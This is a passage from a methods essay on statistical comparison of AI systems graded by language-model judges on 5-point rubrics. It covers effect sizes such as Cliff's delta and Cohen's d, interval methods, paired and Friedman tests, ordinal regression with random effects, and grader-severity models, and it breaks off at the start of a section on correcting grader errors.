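**Epsilon-squared** measures the size of the overall difference among the systems. It equals the tie-corrected Kruskal-Wallis H divided by N − 1, which here is 6.77/119 = 0.057. About 6% of the variation in the 120 ranks is between systems, and the rest is between answers from the same system. Epsilon-squared can't be negative, so it would average above zero even if the systems were identical. That average would be 3/119, or 0.025.

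*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) divides 3,113 sentence pairs into four classes by their logical structure and compares how much people disagree about whether one sentence follows from the other. Epsilon-squared is 0.036, which implies an H of about 112 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. The four-system example has a larger epsilon-squared, but its p-value is 0.080 because it has 26 times less data.

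These numbers mean little to someone who only wants to know which system to use. *Benchmarks*, a guide to effect sizes, recommends translating them into raw units or differences in proportions. In the example, 21 of D's 30 answers scored 4 or 5, compared with 12 of A's, a gap of 30 percentage points. A random answer from D scores higher than a random answer from A 56% of the time, lower 19% and the same 25%. The researcher should choose a cut-off such as "4 or better" before grading, since choosing it afterwards can exaggerate the gap.

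If the systems answered the same questions, delta can also be computed as the share of questions on which D scores higher minus the share on which A does. In the matched version of the example, D scores higher on 21 questions and ties on nine, so this delta is 0.70 instead of 0.37. Meissel and Yao (2024) argue in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure* that matching makes an estimate more reliable but is usually no reason to report a larger effect. The two figures measure different things and either can be right, but a paper has to specify which one it reports.

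### What the intervals allow

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For delta, the uncertainty depends on how much the individual answers differ in their win rates. Each answer gets its own delta against the whole of the other system. One of D's 5s beats 27 of A's answers and ties with three, so its delta is 0.9. D's 4s get 0.5, its 3s −0.17 and its 2s −0.7. Feng and Cliff (2004), in *Monte Carlo Evaluation of Ordinal d with Improved Confidence Interval*, combine these values into a variance. For two groups of n answers each it is

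$$s^2 = \frac{n^2\left[\sum_i(\delta_{i} - \delta)^2 + \sum_j(\delta_{j} - \delta)^2\right] - \sum_i\sum_j(\delta_{ij} - \delta)^2}{n^2(n-1)^2}$$

where δᵢ and δⱼ are the deltas of the individual answers in the two groups, and δᵢⱼ is 1, 0 or −1 for a single pairing. For A and D, the three sums are 6.77, 8.26 and 548, so s is 0.131.

The simplest interval would be 0.37 ± 2.00 × 0.131, or 0.11 to 0.63. Feng and Cliff adjust it because delta can't exceed 1 and its variance shrinks as it gets close to 1:

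$$\frac{\delta - \delta^3 \pm t s\sqrt{(1-\delta^2)^2 + t^2 s^2}}{1 - \delta^2 + t^2 s^2}$$

With t = 2.00, the interval is 0.09 to 0.60. For d, the usual approximation to the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_A+n_D}{n_A n_D} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_A+n_D)}} = 0.27$$

so the interval runs from 0.19 to 1.24. The table gives both measures for every pair, with no correction for the number of pairs.

| Pair | Cliff's delta | 95% interval | Cohen's d | 95% interval |
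|---|---|---|---|---|
| D over A | 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.19 to 1.24 |
| B or C over A | 0.21 | −0.07 to 0.47 | 0.38 | −0.13 to 0.89 |
| D over B or C | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.42 | 0.31 | −0.20 to 0.82 |
| B over C | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.51 to 0.51 |

D's advantage over A could be slight, with D winning only 9 percentage points more of the pairings than it loses, or it could be very large. The data fit poorly with A being better than D. B and C have identical counts and a p-value of 1.00, but this doesn't show that they are equal, because with 30 answers each, the data are still compatible with a true delta of 0.28 in either direction.

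Each of the six intervals has its own 5% chance of missing the true value, so multiple testing is a problem here too. Widening the intervals fixes this. With the Bonferroni threshold of 2.64 in place of 2.00, the interval for D over A runs from −0.001 to 0.65. With the Steel-Dwass threshold of 2.57, it runs from 0.009 to 0.65. The difference is significant under Steel-Dwass but not under Bonferroni, yet the two intervals are practically the same. This is probably the best argument for the third view, because the choice between two reasonable corrections hardly matters. The researcher still has to decide how many intervals to correct for.

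### When delta and d disagree

Delta uses only the order of the scores, while d uses their numerical values, so the two can conflict on a 5-point scale. Suppose one system always scores 3 and another scores 2 half the time and 5 the other half. Each system scores higher in half of the pairings, so delta is 0. The second system's mean is 3.5 and the pooled standard deviation is 1.06, so d is 0.47 in its favor. If the second system instead scores 5 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, both means are 3 and d is 0. But the first system scores higher in two thirds of the pairings, so delta is 0.33 in its favor.

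Both measures are valid. Delta suits a user who runs each query once and wants the better answer most often. A user who cares about the total quality of many answers would want d or the difference in means, but only if the scores measure quality in equal steps. Delta does not require equal steps because, as Feng and Cliff point out, rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect it.

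Unequal steps between rubric scores often change d very little. If the step from 3 to 4 were three times as large as the others, d for A against D would fall only from 0.72 to 0.70. Both systems use most of the scale and D does better at every cut-off, so D leads by a similar amount under any sensible spacing.

When a grader gives mostly 5s, d is more misleading. Suppose one system scores 5 on all 30 answers and another scores 5 on 24 and 4 on six. Their means differ by only 0.2 points, but the scores barely vary, so d is 0.70, nearly the same as for A and D, whose means differ by 0.7 points. Delta is 0.20. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) warns that researchers often neglect how d depends on the pooled standard deviation.

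Ties pull delta toward zero. A quarter of the pairings between A and D are ties. D wins 75% of the other 672, so wins minus losses are 0.50 of those untied pairings. A grader that gives more tied scores would produce a smaller delta for the same two systems, so deltas from different graders or scales are not directly comparable. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately avoids most of this problem.

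### Where the labels come from

Papers that report delta usually label it "negligible" below 0.147, "small" from 0.147 to 0.33, "medium" from 0.33 to 0.474, and "large" above that. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies these labels to a model grader's scores, and *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies them to counts of the brands that language models recommend. By these labels, D's advantage over A is medium, and its interval runs from negligible to large.

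The cut-offs come from a 2006 conference paper by Jeanine Romano, Jeffrey Kromrey and others (not the Romano and colleagues in the earlier sections). Few people seem to have read it. Choi could not access it and took the numbers from the documentation of an R package that cites it.

The cut-offs for delta can be traced to Cohen's d. In 1988, the psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large. He also calculated how much two normal curves that far apart fail to overlap, as a share of the total area they cover, and got 14.7%, 33.0% and 47.4%. These match the cut-offs for delta digit for digit. Meissel and Yao treat delta as the degree of non-overlap and use it as a "bridge" to d, so that a delta of 0.33 becomes a d of 0.50.

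However, delta is not the degree of non-overlap. The system that always scores 3 and the one that scores 2 or 5 have no scores in common, so their non-overlap is 100%, but their delta is 0. *standardized differences*, a guide to effect sizes in R, accordingly lists Cohen's non-overlap measure separately from the rank-based measure of dominance. For two normal curves with equal spread, the correct conversion is

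$$\delta = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because the difference between two random scores varies more than a single score does.

| Label begins at | Cohen's d | Non-overlap | Usual cut-off for delta | Delta for normal curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 14.7% | 0.147 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 33.0% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
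| Large | 0.8 | 47.4% | 0.474 | 0.43 |

The usual cut-offs are therefore stricter than Cohen's, corresponding to d values of about 0.26, 0.60 and 0.90. *Cliff's Delta Calculator* (Macbeth, Razumiejczyk and Ledesma, 2011) includes a real dataset that allows a rough check. The scores were compatible with a normal distribution, d was 0.63, and delta was 0.35 in size. The normal formula predicts a delta of 0.34, while the non-overlap conversion predicts 0.40.

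The error can change how a paper describes an effect. Choi's main comparison has a delta of −0.284 (interval −0.332 to −0.235), which Choi calls small "in the convention". With cut-offs that match Cohen's, the effect would be just inside the medium range.

It also affects Meissel and Yao's own example, in which teachers at two schools rated students on a 4-point scale. Meissel and Yao found d = 0.31 from the raw scores and d = 0.16 by converting a delta of 0.12, and they attribute the difference to bias in d. The normal formula converts 0.12 to 0.21, so about a third of the difference comes from the conversion. The intervals are also wide (−0.17 to 0.39 for delta and −0.23 to 0.85 for the raw d), so the example is weak evidence about bias in either direction.

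Even correct cut-offs would be arbitrary. Cohen himself wrote that "small", "medium" and "large" are relative to the field and the research method, as *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* notes. The 2006 paper was about the National Survey of Student Engagement (NSSE), whose own guide to statistics now uses d values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for small, medium and large. Nobody has established comparable values for rubric scores from model graders. A researcher who reports the delta, the interval and the raw gap can omit the label without losing information.

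### The largest difference is too large

The largest of several estimated gaps tends to be an overestimate, and it is the one a researcher comparing four systems naturally reports. Suppose that four systems are identical and each has 30 answers. Their mean scores still differ by chance, each with a standard error of 1/√30 = 0.18 standard deviations. The gap between the highest and lowest of four independent normal values averages 2.06 standard errors, so the largest d averages 2.06 × 0.18 = 0.38. With eight identical systems it averages 0.52, which Cohen would call a medium effect. The largest delta among four identical systems averages about 0.2, a small effect by the usual labels.

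We can't correct D's advantage over A by subtracting 0.38 from 0.72, because the inflation depends on the true gaps, which are unknown. If D were far better than A and the other two were in between, D and A would be at the ends in nearly every experiment, and the largest gap would be about right on average. If all four were close, chance would determine which pair had the largest gap, and most of that gap would be noise.

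Reporting only significant differences inflates them further. Suppose two systems truly differ by d = 0.3 and each has 30 answers. A t test is significant only if the observed d is above about 0.52, which happens in about 20% of experiments. The observed d in those experiments averages 0.66, more than twice the true value. The third view avoids this selection if the researcher reports all six pairs, whatever their p-values. Adding an effect size only to the pair that tested significant helps little.

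Averages of absolute gaps have a similar bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two model graders score two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per answer, on a 10-point scale. The mean absolute gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other, but these means would be above zero even if neither set of answers were better. Averaged over both graders, the two sets scored 9.3 and 9.4. Neither grader's scores differed significantly between the sets, and Yagubyan emphasizes magnitudes and intervals alongside the p-values.

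More data reduces the inflation. With 300 answers per system, the largest d between any two of four identical systems averages 0.12. Estimating the gap again on new questions removes the inflation, because the researcher chose the pair before seeing the new scores.

### Bootstrap intervals from small samples

Many evaluation papers calculate their intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, as the Romano-Wolf method does, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting deltas. It needs no formula and works for nearly any statistic, but it treats the observed answers as the whole population. None of D's 30 answers scored 1, so no resample of D's scores can contain a 1, even if D would score 1 on one question in fifty.

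In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case with fewer than 100 items. On matched pass-or-fail scores, none of the bootstrap methods reached its intended coverage even at 100 items. One variant, which adds a little noise to each resample, kept its intended coverage on 5-point scores, but its intervals became too wide as the samples grew. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. These simulations cover means and differences between matched means, so they are only indirect evidence about delta for independent answers.

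Feng and Cliff tested their formula for delta in simulations. With 30 observations per group, its intervals contained the true delta in 92% to 96% of the 2,000 experiments simulated for each of 24 conditions. Coverage fell below 94% only when the true delta was above 0.8. Their simulated scores were continuous, so the formula's behavior is less certain when a quarter of the pairings are ties. It is still a reasonable default for independent answers with a delta near 0.4.

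If every answer from one system outscores every answer from the other, each bootstrap resample gives a delta of exactly 1, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Feng and Cliff use a separate formula for the lower limit in that case, (n − z²)/(n + z²), with z = 1.96. With 30 answers per system, their interval runs from 0.77 to 1.

With any method, extra runs of the grader on the same scenario should not count as extra evidence about the system. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* has 30 scenarios per group and several grader scores for each, so it averages the scores for each scenario and then resamples whole scenarios. After averaging, a scenario with a mean of 4.2 beats one with a mean of 4.0, where single scores would often have tied, so the delta is usually not comparable with one calculated from single scores.

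### Do intervals bring thresholds back?

Critics can object that an interval is only a significance test in another form. A 95% interval excludes zero in almost exactly the cases where the matching test gives p below 0.05, so a reader can convert one into the other. Papers that use intervals often do this too. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* uses an "exclude-zero criterion" for its headline results, which is a 5% test. Applied to six pairs without wider intervals, it would produce false positives about as often as six uncorrected tests.

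To discourage yes-or-no readings, Arawjo's toolkit draws four nested intervals, from 68% to 99%, in fading shades and without a dot at the mean. But the same output groups statistically tied systems into bands and summarizes the result at the 5% level. Researchers want to know which system won, and a tool that didn't show this would probably have few users.

The objection is right about how people use intervals, but an interval still gives more information than a p-value. The interval from 0.09 to 0.60 excludes zero and also shows how small or large the difference could plausibly be. From a p-value of 0.010 alone, a reader can judge only whether the difference is zero.

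It is harder to decide which values to compare the interval with. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026), which is about non-significant results in finance, argues that authors should state the smallest effect that would matter, give a source for it and defend it. No single threshold works for every study, because the threshold depends on whether a change of that size would alter a decision. Researchers who read a non-significant result as "no effect" implicitly assume that anything inside their interval is too small to matter. The paper calls a null claim bounded if the relevant edge of the interval is below the stated threshold, and vacuous otherwise.

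For example, the delta between B and C is 0, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.28. If only a delta of 0.33 or more would matter, the researcher can report that any gap is too small to be important. If a delta of 0.15 would matter, the researcher can't claim that B and C are equivalent, because 30 answers per system are too few to rule out a gap of that size.

Rahman and colleagues made this kind of claim when they checked whether their two sets of real code were similar enough to compare. Because all the p-values were above 0.05, they concluded that the sets did not differ significantly. But classes averaged 74 lines of code in the older set and 188 in the newer one (p = 0.259), and the reported standard deviations imply a d of about 0.53. A few very long classes may account for much of the gap in means. Still, a nonsignificant difference of that size is not evidence that the sets are comparable,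 and an interval for delta would have shown how large a difference the test could rule out.

A team can also set a threshold in points based on a decision it has to make. Suppose that D costs more to run than A, and the team thinks the extra cost is worthwhile if D's mean score is at least half a point higher. The observed gap is 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.21, before any widening to account for comparing six pairs. Even a significant p-value would not show that the gap is at least half a point, since the interval extends well below that. The team can't yet tell whether D is worth the money, and it would need about four times as many questions to halve the width of the interval.

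## Fourth view: model the ordinal scores and their dependence

Most of the tests and intervals so far have treated the 120 scores in the four-system example as independent. Few evaluations produce independent scores, because researchers usually give every system the same prompts and often have the model grader score each answer several times to average out its noise. Either practice violates the independence assumption of Kruskal-Wallis. In the fourth view, the analysis should reflect how the scores were produced, and one statistical model can represent the ordinal scale, the prompts, the graders and the repeats.

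Counting repeats as new answers makes chance differences look significant, while ignoring shared prompts makes real differences harder to detect.

### Five gradings of one answer

Suppose the grader scores each answer in the four-system example five times and gives the same score every time. The resulting 600 scores contain no more information than the first 120. Running Kruskal-Wallis on all 600 raises H from 6.8 to 34 and lowers the p-value from 0.080 to about 0.0000002. The tie-corrected H equals epsilon-squared times N − 1, and repeating the scores leaves epsilon-squared at 0.057 but raises N − 1 from 119 to 599. Even two identical gradings per answer give H = 13.6 and p = 0.0035.

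Grading the same answer again adds some information because model graders do not always give the same score. How much it adds depends on ρ, the correlation between two gradings of the same answer. If n answers get m gradings each, the averaged scores carry about as much information as n/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) answers graded once. The table applies this formula to 30 answers per system. Its second column is the approximate false-positive rate of a 5% global test on four identical systems when the researcher counts the five gradings of each answer as separate answers.

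| Correlation between gradings | False positives | Worth of 30 answers graded 5 times | Most that any number of gradings can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67% | 30 answers | 30 answers |
| 0.9 | 64% | 33 answers | 33 answers |
| 0.7 | 56% | 39 answers | 43 answers |
| 0.5 | 46% | 50 answers | 60 answers |

A noisier grader gains more from repeats, but the false-positive rate is far above 5% in every row.

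Data on real graders suggest that repeatability varies a lot from one question to the next. Yagubyan also asked the two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers to each of the 29 questions was better, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. The median was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, but each grader had eight questions with rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's output, reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so easier comparisons would probably be more stable. Rubric scores may also behave differently from choices between two answers.

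*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* reports results for seven graders that scored the same outputs with an original prompt and with three trivial variations of it, which added typos, line breaks or synonyms. The paper estimates how much of the variation in inferred quality was real rather than estimation error. Among the five 5-point criteria of the HelpSteer-2 benchmark, the real share was 77% to 89% for complexity but 40% to 68% for coherence. By convention, 70% is acceptable. A low share does not necessarily mean that a grader is erratic, because a grader that gives nearly every answer the same score also leaves little variation to measure.

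The simplest remedy is to reduce each answer's gradings to one number, such as their mean or median, before testing. With five identical copies of each grading, this brings H back to 6.8. The median avoids the mean's assumption that the steps between scores are equal. A researcher can instead keep all the gradings and run a permutation test that shuffles whole answers, keeping each answer's five scores together. The same approaches apply when a system answers each prompt several times, because those answers share the prompt's difficulty.

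### The same prompts for every system

When every system answers the same prompts, an unpaired test counts differences in prompt difficulty as noise. Derrick and White, in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, measured the effect on 5-point survey items. They drew pairs of correlated normal values and cut each value into five categories. With 30 pairs, a correlation of 0.75 and medians one category apart, the Mann-Whitney test detected the difference in 43% of samples and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the pairing, in 90%. When there was no difference, Mann-Whitney gave a false positive in about 0.05% of samples instead of 5%. With uncorrelated pairs, the two tests had almost the same power, 46% for Mann-Whitney and 44% for Wilcoxon.

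The four-system example changes in the same way if all four systems answered the same 30 questions. The counts for A and D stay the same, and the table shows their paired scores, which have a correlation of about 0.65.

| | D scores 2 | D scores 3 | D scores 4 | D scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A scores 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A scores 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| A scores 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
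| A scores 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The signed-rank test drops the ten ties and ranks the other 20 differences by absolute size. The fifteen differences of one point share the rank 8, and the five differences of two points share the rank 18. D is ahead on 13 of the one-point differences and on all of the two-point ones, so its ranks add up to 13 × 8 + 5 × 18 = 194, against 2 × 8 = 16 for A. If the systems were equal, each rank sum would have an expected value of 105 and a standard deviation of 25.4. So z = 3.50 and p = 0.0005, or 0.003 after a Bonferroni correction for six pairs. Mann-Whitney gave p = 0.010 before correction on the same 60 scores.

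The signed-rank test treats a gain from 1 to 2 as equal to a gain from 4 to 5, so it is not purely ordinal. The sign test avoids this by counting only wins. Here D wins 18 questions and A wins 2, so p = 0.0004.

How the test handles ties matters in small samples. Pratt's version ranks the ties along with the other differences, then drops them. In Derrick and White's simulation with ten pairs, this raised the power from 30% to 42%. With 30 pairs, the two versions were nearly identical.

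The matched global test is the Friedman test. Within a question, scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5 become ranks of 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, and the test compares each system's rank sum Rⱼ with the sum expected if the systems were equal:

$$Q = \frac{\dfrac{12}{nk(k+1)}\displaystyle\sum_{j}\left(R_j - \frac{n(k+1)}{2}\right)^2}{1 - \dfrac{\sum(t^3-t)}{n(k^3-k)}}$$

Here n is the number of questions, k is the number of systems, and t is the size of each group of tied scores within a question. In one arrangement of the example, the correlation between the scores of each pair of systems is between 0.65 and 0.83. The rank sums are 56.5 for A, 76 for B, 75.5 for C and 92 for D, compared with an expected 75 for each. The numerator is 12.65 and the denominator is 0.59, so Q = 21.4 and p is below 0.0001. Kruskal-Wallis still gives p = 0.080, but the matched global test now agrees with the matched test of A against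 D.

The Friedman test extends the sign test, so it discards the size of the differences. According to R-bloggers' *Beware the Friedman test*, its efficiency relative to an analysis of variance is 0.955k/(k + 1) for k systems when the data are normal, or 0.76 for four systems. It would need about 100 questions where the analysis of variance needs 76. Agresti and Pendergast (1986) proposed ranking all the scores together and then running a matched analysis on the ranks, which can be substantially more powerful. For rubric scores, the Friedman test is still a large improvement on an unmatched test whenever prompts differ much in difficulty.

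### One equation for scores, systems and prompts

A cumulative-link model, also called ordinal logistic regression, uses the earlier picture of a score as a band on a hidden, continuous scale of quality. The basic version is

$$\log\frac{P(Y \le j)}{P(Y > j)} = c_j - \beta_s, \qquad j = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

Y is the score, and the four thresholds c₁ to c₄ separate the five scores. The coefficient βₛ shifts system s along the hidden scale. A higher βₛ makes a score below any given threshold less likely. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so it does not assume equal steps between scores.

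Fitting this model to the original example, with A's coefficient fixed at 0, gives thresholds of −2.79, −1.20, 0.43 and 2.17. The coefficients are 0.72 for both B and C and 1.24 for D. The fitted model predicts that 69% of D's answers score 4 or 5, and 70% of them did. Raising e to the difference between two coefficients gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of scoring above any given threshold rise.

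| Comparison | Difference in coefficients | Standard error | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D over A | 1.24 | 0.48 | 3.4 | 1.3 to 8.8 | 0.010 |
| B or C over A | 0.72 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 5.2 | 0.13 |
| D over B or C | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 0.7 to 4.2 | 0.27 |

The global question is now whether all four coefficients are equal, and the pairwise question is whether two particular coefficients are equal. For the global question, a likelihood-ratio test comparing this fit with one that gives every system the same coefficient has a statistic of 6.9 and a p-value of 0.075. The global and pairwise p-values are almost the same as those from the rank tests because the score test, another standard test of the coefficients, gives the Kruskal-Wallis H multiplied by N/(N − 1), here 120/119.

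An ordinal model therefore does not remove the disagreement between the global and pairwise tests when the answers really are independent. Its advantage is that a researcher can add terms for the dependence:

$$\log\frac{P(Y \le j)}{P(Y > j)} = c_j - (\beta_s + u_q + v_{sq})$$

The term u_q is the difficulty of question q, and v_sq is whatever is specific to system s's answer to that question. Both are random effects, so the model treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. Including u_q accounts for the matching by question, and including v_sq prevents five gradings of one answer from being counted as five answers.

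A tutorial from tidyverse, a family of packages for the programming language R, uses a simpler version of this model. Three systems answered 25 questions about R three times each, and a model grader marked every answer incorrect, partially correct or correct. With only the first answers, the global p-value was 0.861. With all 225 scores and a random effect for each question, it was 0.273. The estimated odds ratio for Claude 4 Sonnet over GPT-4.1 rose from 1.20 to 1.73, with a 90% interval of 0.92 to 3.26. The tutorial's model has no v_sq term, so it treats a system's three answers to a question as independent given the question's difficulty. A system may well make the same mistake in all three answers, so 0.273 is probably too small.

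### Pulling the estimates together

The same approach allows partial pooling, an alternative to correcting p-values. The researcher treats the system coefficients, too, as draws from a common distribution, which pulls each estimate toward the average. The pull is strong when the systems differ by no more than chance would produce and weak when they clearly differ.

In the four-system example, the estimates lie at −0.67, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.57 from their average, so their variance is 0.26. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.11, which leaves 0.15 for real differences. The model multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by 0.15/0.26, or about 57%. D's advantage over A shrinks from 1.24 to 0.71, and the odds ratio from 3.4 to 2.0. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 1.4. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the 0.15, which is large with only four systems.

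Pooling reduces both false positives and the exaggeration of the largest difference, whereas p-value corrections address only false positives. But it does not guarantee control of the familywise error rate. Like Fisher's rule, it also gives little protection against chance differences among the other systems when one baseline is much worse than the rest. The baseline makes the estimated variation among systems large, so the model barely pulls their estimates together. A researcher can avoid this by leaving the baseline out of the pool.

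### Does treating the scores as numbers do harm?

An ordinal model is harder to use than a t test, so its supporters need to show that the t test misleads. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed every article in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the term for survey items with ordered answers. There were 68, according to the slides *Ordinal Models*, and all treated the ordered answers as plain numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and inversions, where the group with the lower true mean gets the higher average score. Averaging several items does not fix these problems. The survey did not measure how many published conclusions were wrong as a result.

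Inversions can arise when one group varies much more than the other. Suppose a steady system's quality has a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and an erratic system's has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 2. The grader converts quality to scores from 1 to 5 using cutoffs at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The erratic system's worst answers can score as low as 1, while its best are capped at 5. The average scores are 4.38 for the steady system and 4.13 for the erratic one, so a t test with a large enough sample would favor the system with the lower true mean.

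A Mann-Whitney test would not find the difference here either, because the erratic system wins 33% of the pairings and loses 33%. The basic cumulative-link model would also miss it, because it allows systems to differ only by a shift. A researcher would need a version with a separate spread for each system. Even then, the claim that the erratic system is better rests on a guess about how good its answers are beyond the top of the rubric. The erratic system scores 1 or 2 on 13% of its answers, while the steady system almost never scores that low, so many users would prefer the steady one.

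Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that researchers should settle this question before choosing a test. They fit four models to a pair of groups (no difference, a constant shift, one group at least as high at every cut-off, and no restriction) and compare how well each predicts the data. If only the unrestricted model fits, neither a t test nor a rank test gives a meaningful summary. This applies to the steady and erratic systems, because the erratic one has more 5s but fewer scores of 4 or above. It doesn't apply to the four-system example, where the systems keep the same order at every cut-off.

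Simulations support using t tests, including those of de Winter and Dodou, which covered 14 kinds of 5-point distribution. In Derrick and White's simulations, the paired t test kept its error rate under control and had 91% power, compared with 90% for the signed-rank test. *Investigation into the effects of using normal distribution* reports acceptable error rates even when many responses are at one end of the scale.

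These results are compatible with Liddell and Kruschke's. De Winter and Dodou measured false positives by drawing both samples from the same distribution, so the groups had equal spreads. Derrick and White also gave both groups the same spread before cutting the values into categories. Neither simulation covers systems with the same underlying mean but different spreads, whose true average scores can differ. The choice of model hardly matters for the four-system example because the fitted thresholds are almost evenly spaced, 1.6 to 1.7 apart. It matters more when scores crowd near the top of the scale and one system is much less consistent than another.

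Another argument for ordinal models is that they can have more power. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) simulated human ratings of generated text. Ordinal models with random effects detected small differences between systems better than models that treated the ratings as numbers, especially when the ratings varied a lot.

### Putting the grader in the model

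A researcher who uses several graders can add a term for each of them. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework for this. A Bayesian model combines the data with a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible beforehand, and returns a range of probable values for each coefficient. The basic model has one coefficient for the system and another for the grader, so a single fit estimates both which system scores higher and how much harsher one grader is than another. Further terms show whether a grader favors a particular system or disagrees with the others on particular questions. With many graders, partial pooling improves the estimates for those that scored only a few answers by drawing on the other graders' scores.

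In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between graders, was below zero, which looks like severe disagreement. Alpha rose substantially when they removed each grader's average harshness from the model's predictions, because the graders had mostly differed by a constant amount. If every grader scores every system, a harsh grader lowers all the scores, which largely cancels out when the systems are compared, but a grader's preference for one system does not cancel out. Dubois and colleagues simulated all their data, so the examples show that the method can separate these effects but not how large the effects are in real graders.

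Real data come from Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, who used Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing. Their model describes the choice between neighboring scores:

$$\log\frac{P(Y = k)}{P(Y = k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The terms are the level θ of the text being rated, the difficulty δ of the rubric item, the severity α of the grader and the threshold τ for moving up to score k. Nine language models rated social media comments for hate speech on ten items, most with five possible answers. Human annotators had already rated the same comments. All nine language models were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. In a wider set of 33, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

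In the same study, reversing the order of the rubric items made four of the nine models significantly stricter, cutting the odds of a higher rating by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The thresholds were also out of order for dehumanization, violence and genocide, the three most extreme items. In a Rasch model, this means that some score is never the most likely one at any level of the trait being measured, so the scale has fewer working steps than its labels suggest. The models still agreed well on these items, with an alpha of 0.76 for violence, so checking agreement would not have revealed the problem. A cumulative-link model would not have revealed it either, because it forces its thresholds into order. The study covers comments written by people, and the size of these effects may differ when graders score AI systems' answers.

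Neither framework can show that the graders are right about quality. If every grader favors long answers, the statistical model will attribute the resulting higher scores to the systems that write them, and only outside evidence such as human labels can correct this bias.

### Where the model can fail

With small samples or few graders, the signed-rank and Friedman tests are safer than an ordinal model. The lowest threshold in the four-system example depends on only four scores of 1. If a system scored 5 on all 30 answers, its coefficient would have no finite estimate, because a larger value would always fit better. Two or three graders are also too few to estimate reliably how much graders vary.

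The basic model also assumes proportional odds, meaning that the odds ratio between two systems is the same at every cut-off. In the example, the odds ratio for D over A is 3.3 for scoring 5, 3.5 for scoring at least 4 and 4.3 for scoring at least 3, so the single estimate of 3.4 describes them well. A single estimate would not describe the steady and erratic systems, because their odds ratio is above 1 at the top cut-off and below 1 at the others. This is a reason to compute the odds ratio at each cut-off from the table of counts before trusting the coefficient. It is a weaker reason to prefer Kruskal-Wallis, which is nearly the same test and detects such crossings no better.

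A Bayesian fit also requires choosing priors. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* recommends Bayesian methods partly because evaluation data are often noisy or limited, but the prior also has the most influence under those conditions. For their 10-point scale, Dubois and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of its probability on gaps of about 0.6 to 1.4 between neighboring thresholds. The gaps in the four-system example are 1.6 to 1.7. Using that prior for a 5-point rubric with 30 answers per system would pull the thresholds closer together than the scores suggest. Refitting with a wider prior shows whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

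Priors also affect claims that two systems are equal. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a difference as negligible if its whole interval lies within 0.18 of zero on the log-odds scale. B and C have identical counts, but the standard error of their difference is 0.47, which is too large to meet this criterion. With a wide prior, the researcher would need roughly 780 answers per system to meet it. With a narrow prior centered on zero, far fewer could be enough, but most of the support for equality would then come from the prior.

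Readers cannot easily check the result, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Anyone can recompute a Kruskal-Wallis test from a table of counts, but checking a model with random effects requires the score for every question, the code and some knowledge of how the fit can fail. The tidyverse tutorial's Bayesian results, for example, show a missing value where one system's name should be. The text gives GPT-4.1 as the baseline, but the numbers match the earlier fit only if Claude 4 Sonnet is. The odds ratio of 0.62 in the unlabeled row therefore compares GPT-4.1 with Claude, and a reader who trusted the text could take it for the reverse. Running the signed-rank and Friedman tests on the same scores is a quick check, and if they point in a different direction from the model, the researcher should find out why before reporting either.

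## Fifth view: correct for the grader's errors before testing

In the fifth view, researchers should use human labels to correct for the grader's errors before running either test. The first four views take the model grader's scores as given, so they can show at most that this grader tends to score D above A. A paper that calls D the better system usually claims that people would judge it better. If the grader rewards something that people don't value, the global and pairwise tests can both be valid for the scores and still lead to the wrong conclusion about that claim.

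### How a grader's preference becomes a significant difference

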